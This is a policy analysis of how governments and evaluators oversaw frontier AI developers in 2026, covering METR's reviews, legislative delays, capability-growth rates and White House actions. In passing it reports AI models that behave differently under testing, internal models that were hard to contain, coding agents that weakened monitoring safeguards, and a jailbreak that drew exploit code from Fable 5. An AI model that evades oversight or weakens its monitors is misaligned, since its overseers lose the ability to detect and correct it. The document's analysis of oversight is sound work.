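In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For METR's spring review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had also supplied other materials and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. METR made small changes to the wording and method but kept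 all its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's main reason weakens as models become more capable, so its conclusion about the July models is little evidence that later models will also be low-risk.

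The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the public report would therefore have reached the same verdict but placed too much confidence in the monitoring. This is the best argument for giving someone outside the company access to the unredacted evidence, although one review of one company can't show how often public reports make safeguards look stronger than they are.

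Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Six METR staff now have company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). The first results, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, appeared in November. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

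The reason is fair, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could add to the danger. But withholding the information leaves the public with a conclusion and few ways to check it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what can get lost. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The confidential version gave a central estimate of just under two times the pace. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the company might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

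The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference is substantive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and Anthropic can take back any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties from an audit.

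METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined the pilot study of AI agents used inside companies that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but each could have declined, and the audits in the companies' accord with the White House are also voluntary. A statute could make access compulsory and leave the work to METR, competing auditors or CAISI, whose own independence is open to question.

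### When disclosure stops helping

Some writers doubt that even complete access would be enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure helps with some kinds of ignorance and fails with others, and that it fails most as AI systems outgrow the people who supervise them. Rost distinguishes six kinds:

1. Proprietary. A company withholds something that outsiders could understand. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is simple enough for a statistician to check, but its formula is a trade secret.
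2. Complexity. There is too much to review. The FDA has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and it can examine each of them but struggles with the total.
3. Regulatory. Technical committees turn words like "fairness" into engineering standards, and the public can't easily see what changed on the way.
4. Epistemic. Nobody has a way to measure the thing in question. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, whereas a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one.
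5. Adversarial. Models may behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.
6. Self-referential. The company sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, so there is no outside overseer to inform.

Rost's main distinction is between the first four kinds and the last two. In the first four, changing the rules or the institutions can improve what an overseer sees. In the last two, either an overseer could be unable to judge the system even with every document, or there is no overseer.

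The evidence for the wider theory is thin, as Rost admits. One person rated six arrangements, from criminal sentencing to voluntary promises by AI companies. The companies with the most capable models were also under the weakest rules, so the ratings can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of poor institutions. The dividing line is also not entirely clear, because Rost says in the summary that disclosure does not solve the fourth kind either.

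Rost also says in advance that finding a highly capable system whose workings are hidden for ordinary commercial reasons would count against the theory. METR's November assessment comes close to such a finding, because Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence from the public to protect it from competitors. The COMPAS formula is kept secret for the same kind of reason. For the public, and for a state that receives only summaries, the first obstacle at the frontier is still that they don't have the company's documents.

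METR's experience also supports part of the theory. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together and could not settle the question even with the documents.

How much disclosure helps therefore depends on what officials want to know. Records can show that a filter was off for eleven months, that a company skipped a test it had promised, or that an agent got into somebody else's network, and officials don't need to understand the model deeply to see this. But records may never settle whether an unreleased model would turn against its makers in a situation nobody has tried. When companies and evaluators are equally unsure, more reports won't help much, and someone has to decide what the company may do in the meantime.

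The sixth kind has a simpler remedy than the fifth. If the problem is that a company judges itself, a government can appoint someone else to do the judging. That requires legal authority and staff, but not a scientific breakthrough.

### What employees have told reporters

Information also leaves companies without permission. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

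Anonymous accounts like these are weak evidence about any particular model. Some of the sources may be repeating one another, alarmed people are more likely to call a journalist, and nobody outside the companies can check what "impossible to control" meant in a given test. But there are enough sources that the worry is probably not limited to a few unhappy people, and the companies did not dispute in their replies that such models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

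According to Mills, staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but under SB 53 and the RAISE Act there would be no transparency reports on the most capable models. The state would have only the quarterly summaries and reports of incidents that met the threshold, so officials would see least of the most dangerous systems.

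Officials can learn from leaks which questions to ask. After Mills's article, a legislator with subpoena power could demand the results of the containment tests, which would be far better evidence than the article. But relying on leaks for oversight is haphazard, and it puts the risk on individuals. SB 53 protects eligible employees who take a concern to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who take it to a reporter.

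## Can rules keep pace with capabilities?

Officials who learn from a company's filing or a newspaper that a model has a dangerous ability still have to write a rule and wait for it to take effect. Models keep improving in the meantime, so how much harm a delay could do depends on how fast they improve.

### How much research AI agents finish alone

Some of the best evidence comes from inside a frontier developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the research tasks that the company's staff give them without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results for two lengths of task:

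| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could manage at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so part of the rise may come from people learning what the agents are good at.

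The averages combine very different results across tasks. From August to mid-October the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. They fail or need help with more than half of the tasks in the table, so OpenAI still needs its researchers. But the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents. A regulator who had last studied the agents in March would have been badly out of date by October.

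### How fast task length doubles

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated how long skilled people take to do each of 170 programming and research tasks, then tested 12 models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

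Progress has since sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months. METR updated its chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

If task length doubles every *d* months, a delay of *L* months multiplies it by

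2^(*L*/*d*).

| Delay | Growth if *d* is 4 months (METR's current figure) | Growth if *d* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review before release | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Quarterly report | 1.7 times | 1.35 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |

Capabilities advance little during a month's review or between quarterly reports at either rate. Rules fall behind mostly while laws are being passed and phased in, and these delays compound. If Congress debated a bill for six months and then gave companies 18 months to prepare, task length would grow 64-fold at the faster rate and 11-fold at the slower one.

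Whether a delay is too long depends on how far off the danger is. Suppose a hazard will appear once models can do tasks eight times as long as today's. That takes three doublings, or 12 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower. A rule that takes effect in 18 months would be six months late in the first case and three months early in the second. Two people who agree about the hazard could disagree about the rule because they trust different estimates of the doubling time.

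The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused much of this acceleration, though METR had no decisive evidence. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through an 18-month delay, task length would grow about 108-fold instead of 23-fold.

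### What task length leaves out

Task length does not measure danger, so a model that can do tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. One narrow ability, such as finding flaws in hospital software, may matter more than average performance across tasks. A model that succeeds half the time may also be good enough for an attacker who can try again, even if it is useless for a job where one mistake is ruinous.

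The measure works best for tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train models on. METR's November update included work that takes judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next also takes judgement, so AI may speed up experiments long before it can run a research programme.

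Real work is messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined the 80% horizon, which is the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. This slower growth is compatible with the rapid improvement in the table of OpenAI's results, because agents can start to succeed occasionally at long tasks well before they become reliable at short ones.

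METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some of its figures rest on very few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

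Regulators can use the trend to estimate roughly how quickly knowledge about coding agents becomes outdated, but not to predict when a catastrophic ability will arrive.

### Five years of the EU AI Act

The European Union started early and still took more than five years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The draft mostly sorted AI by its use, with strict rules for uses such as screening job applicants. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to adapt the act to generative models.

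- December 2023: negotiators agreed on the main terms, including duties for general-purpose models.
- August 2024: the act entered into force.
- August 2025: the duties for new general-purpose models began to apply.
- August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

At METR's older doubling time of seven months, task length grows about 500-fold in the 63 months from proposal to enforcement. Counting from the proposal is harsh because it was not aimed at frontier models. It is fairer to count the 32 months from the December 2023 agreement to enforcement, which still gives 24-fold growth at the slower rate and 256-fold at the faster one.

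The act identifies the most dangerous models mainly by the computing power used to train them, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Nine months after negotiators settled on this approach, OpenAI's o1 made training computation a poorer guide to capability. But the European Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk, without reopening the law. A separate code of practice, finished in July 2025, specifies what companies should test and report, and officials can update it much more easily than the act.

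The EU also has stronger enforcement powers than the American states. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU's law is therefore fairly strong, and its main weakness was how long it took to put in place.

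### Three bills in Congress

Late in 2026, members of Congress produced three bills that go well beyond disclosure. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
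|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main safety requirement | Standards that the government writes | A licence for each advanced model | No binding federal standards |
| Power to block | The Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders | No release without approval | The government can block dangerous models |
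| Recursive self-improvement | Limits on the growth of capabilities, and minimum human oversight | No direct limits | No direct limits |

SAFE has the widest reach. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release, which would close much of the gap that Kwon and Casper found in existing laws. MONITOR would require approval before release, but that requirement alone would not stop a company from using an unapproved model for research. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

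Hashim and colleagues think SAFE's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. There are good reasons to wait, since the regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards, and companies need time to comply. But at the growth rate METR currently estimates, models could do tasks 23 times as long by the time the standards applied.

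In practice, the delay would be longer than 18 months because SAFE is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors were asking for comments when they published the outline in November. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters will have to start again in the next one. If SAFE became law in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028.

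### Limiting the rate of growth

SAFE would let CAISI require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also demand a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Most proposals for faster regulation try to shorten the delay, *L* in the formula. A limit on growth would instead lengthen the doubling time, *d*, which would give every other part of the system more time to work. If *d* rose from four months to 12, the length of tasks that models can do would grow 2.8-fold during an 18-month delay, rather than 23-fold.

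In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this approach "pacing", meaning moderating when AIs above a given level of capability get built. The week before, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could start alone. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, and may steal American algorithms, so slower American progress would leave them with less to copy. This would reduce the problem of foreign competition but not remove it, because Chinese developers also do capable research of their own.

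The limit would be hard to enforce for the same reasons as a ban. CAISI can measure capabilities only once a model exists, and better algorithms weaken any cap on computing power. Even a regulator that limited both capabilities and computing power would have to choose which tests to use to measure capability. A company's models might then do badly on those tests while improving at everything else.

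Human oversight is easier to define. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A rule could require a person to approve any change to such safeguards. Lorica doubts that lawmakers can define recursive self-improvement well enough to ban it. He finds it more practical to make companies evaluate a model before they use it to build the next one, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment is enough. Under SAFE, the government would set the standards and do the testing.

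A ban on fully automated research would cause little disruption today, because agents still need help with most of OpenAI's longer tasks. It would be more disruptive once companies have reorganised their work around agents that can work without help. Collingridge's advice to act before a technology becomes entrenched applies unusually well here, because OpenAI's own figures show what is changing and how fast.

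### Where licensing fits badly

SAFE and MONITOR both use what *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls approval regulation. The regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. This changes companies' behaviour well before any decision. They test more than they otherwise would, and a company that will need approval for its next product has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

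Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this work for medicines, and frontier AI meets some of them poorly.

A drug is one molecule, so medicines regulators can combine results from thousands of patients who all took the same thing. An AI model keeps changing, so officials have to decide how much change makes it a new model that needs new approval. With a low threshold they will have to review a constant stream of updates, but a high one could let a company improve an approved model step by step until the original tests mean very little.

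They also know roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors can detect the damage and use trials to estimate how often it occurs. Nobody can estimate the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. AI testers often try to provoke bad behaviour, but they mostly test for what they have already imagined. Financial supervisors had the same problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

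An unapproved AI model can do harm before release because it can be stolen or its developer can use it internally, whereas an unapproved drug in storage is fairly harmless. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for large training runs, or even for operating a big data centre. Requiring approval that early would make a licence more useful against loss of control, but officials would have to decide before there was a model to test.

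Even the FDA is weak at monitoring drugs after approval. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. Monitoring after release matters more for AI, because users keep finding new abilities in models that are already in use.

Staffing is another constraint. In 2022, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners to examine an industry that already produced standard quarterly reports. An AI regulator would need far fewer people because there are so few frontier developers, but it would have to compete with those developers to hire from a small pool of specialists.

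Licensing is still possible. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the conditions for it could develop, and some have. Since they wrote, government testers have examined many models, and METR has worked inside a frontier developer. Enormous training runs are also hard to hide from the companies that rent out the chips. But catastrophic risk is still poorly understood, so a licence would be better at confirming that a company had done specified tests and fixed known faults than at proving a model safe.

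Congress expanded the FDA's powers over medicines in stages over 56 years, from the laws of 1906 and 1938 to a requirement in 1962 for proof that drugs work. Each expansion drew on a crisis and on better science. Carpenter and Ezell see a similar path for AI, starting with light rules and learning from them, but they concede that the most severe risks could do damage that is hard to recover from. If AI rules develop as slowly as the FDA's did, they could come too late to prevent such damage.

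### Ways to shorten the delay

Emergency powers are the quickest remedy because an official can use them before standards are finished, but they work only if the official knows enough to use them. SAFE's evaluators would probably not be in place for most of the first 18 months. During that time, the Commerce Secretary would have the authority to stop a model but would often have to rely on its developer for evidence that it was dangerous.

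The legal trigger for government action matters as much as the speed. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes SAFE's power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials could probably meet either test for a model that was attacking hospitals. They would struggle to do so for an internal model whose only known danger was that it could build a stronger one, because that danger is serious but not immediate. Narrow triggers protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they also require the government to prove its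 case before it can act, as the EPA had to do with asbestos while sales continued.

An agency that can revise its standards doesn't need a new law each time the models change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold each developer's safety framework to minimum standards, which an agency could raise over time. Revision can still be slow. The EPA proposed its asbestos rule in January 1986 and took about three and a half years to finalize it. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about 1,400-fold in that time. An AI regulator would need a much shorter procedure, perhaps with temporary standards that expire unless it confirms them after a full hearing. Faster procedures give companies less chance to object and courts less to review, so they make more sense for rules about testing than for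 an order that could close a business.

Lawmakers could also tie duties to measured capability rather than the calendar. For example, they could require a company to submit a new assessment whenever the task length of its best internal model doubled. At today's pace, that would mean a report about every four months. If the doubling time fell to two months, reports would arrive every two months without any change in the law. Under a quarterly rule, task length could grow 2.8-fold between reports at that speed.

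A trigger like this depends on good measurements, and the November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". If a duty begins when models can complete tasks of a fixed length, such as those that take a person a month, a measurement error of a factor of 2.3 could make it start almost five months early or late at the current pace of progress. A duty that begins when a model doubles its predecessor's score on the same tests is less exposed to such errors, because many of them affect both scores and cancel out.

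Companies could still delay a trigger by testing less, or by testing a model before connecting it to the tools that make it most capable. Regulators would need to run some of the tests themselves, using questions the developer has not seen, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. They could also track signs that are harder to hide than a test score. OpenAI has proposed that developers publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, and ARI wants the government to be able to see how far AI research has become automated. An obvious candidate is the share of research tasks that agents finish unaided, which OpenAI already measures. A rule could require every frontier developer to report it using the same definition.

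## What US government pressure achieved in 2026

None of the frontier AI bills in Congress had become law by early December 2026, but the Trump administration tried to influence AI companies through testing agreements, private requests, an export-control letter and a signed pledge. The year is therefore a rough test of what government attention can do with almost no new federal law. Officials changed when companies released their models and to whom, but had little effect on training or internal use.

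### A model that Anthropic held back itself

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* explains that the company decided against a general release because of the model's large gain in capabilities. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that these partners soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

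In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. Its reasons were security and a possible shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint."

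The objection had no legal force, and Anthropic eventually expanded further than it had planned. By early June it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, so the objection delayed the expansion by about six weeks at most. Officials may have influenced the security conditions for new partners, but Anthropic says it also worked on the expansion with existing partners, the security industry and open-source software maintainers.

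On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. This makes the tests more informative, because a tester whose requests are repeatedly refused learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

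The agreements are voluntary, and so are any improvements that companies make in response to the results. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, so the events of 2026 can explain only the three new agreements and some changes to the old ones.

### The June executive order

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a revised version on 2 June. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey thought Sacks had won little more than a delay,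 because the two versions were otherwise nearly the same.

The order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process that works roughly like this:

1. Security agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
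2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count.
3. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. The tests cover only hacking, so a model could be very good at automating AI research, or at helping someone make a pathogen, without being covered. The review takes place before a release, so it would not apply to a model that a company kept entirely to itself. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

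### How Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence anyway, under a different law. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for a small number of Glasswing partners and had fewer. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to let foreign nationals use either version without a licence. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

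Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

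The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this early access did not prevent a crisis three days after release, once an outside company had found something new. A review before release can't replace a plan for dealing with what people find afterwards.

### A law written for exports

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls using one to control who may use an AI model unprecedented.

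Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The regulation that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to almost all foreigners and identified no such use. A more basic problem is that access to Fable 5 may not count as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US can count as one, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Fable 5 users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

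Commerce could answer that access to Fable 5 gives away some of the technology, because foreign developers can train their own models on its answers. But the same rules do not treat a finished program as a release of its source code, even though an engineer can reconstruct some of the code with enough work. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

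Even if a court accepted Commerce's reading, export law would be an odd way to stop people from using a model. It stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so they might not apply to an open model once its developer has published it.

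In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and that CAISI's part of the department made such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but they leave it unclear why this gap justified withdrawing the model.

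Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter with twelve questions for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They wanted to know whether other available models had the same ability, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act, and what would have to happen for the order to be lifted.

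### The terms of the return

Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, but Anthropic initially restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations.

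In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for present and future releases. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or appeal.

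Anthropic also trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the filter made almost no difference to what an attacker could do.

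The other changes may matter more. Anthropic offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it also began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has four parts:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
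- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first part, because weaker models could do the same thing. An agreed scale would have given Commerce a reason to leave Fable 5 alone in June, and could give officials a reason to act quickly against a worse jailbreak.

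### OpenAI's request and the customer lists

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

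OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration had cleared a broad release by 8 July. No law required OpenAI to wait, and the request did not affect how it trained GPT-5.6 or used it internally.

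Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the early customers. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, which is less than asking for approval. But Axios's source said Lutnick had wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

In mid-July CNBC reported that officials would also decide who joined Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises the report, which relied on two unnamed people. One of them expected the government to do this through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. The June order had called for such a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, and that part of the order does not mention approving customers. A White House official replied that the government does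 not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

It is unclear how long any such control lasted. Anthropic still limits its Mythos models to vetted organisations, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the vetting as the company's own and invites security teams and life scientists to apply.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

The testing framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August, the White House reviewed a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had finalised the framework but still had not published it.

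Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a company could otherwise train its model to pass them. That reason does not apply to how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework changed what companies did or whether officials applied the same rules to all of them.

### The September accord

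On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the same event Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

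The accord had four commitments but no dates and no penalties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. The dates came on 3 December, 65 days later, after the companies met a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

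| Commitment | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
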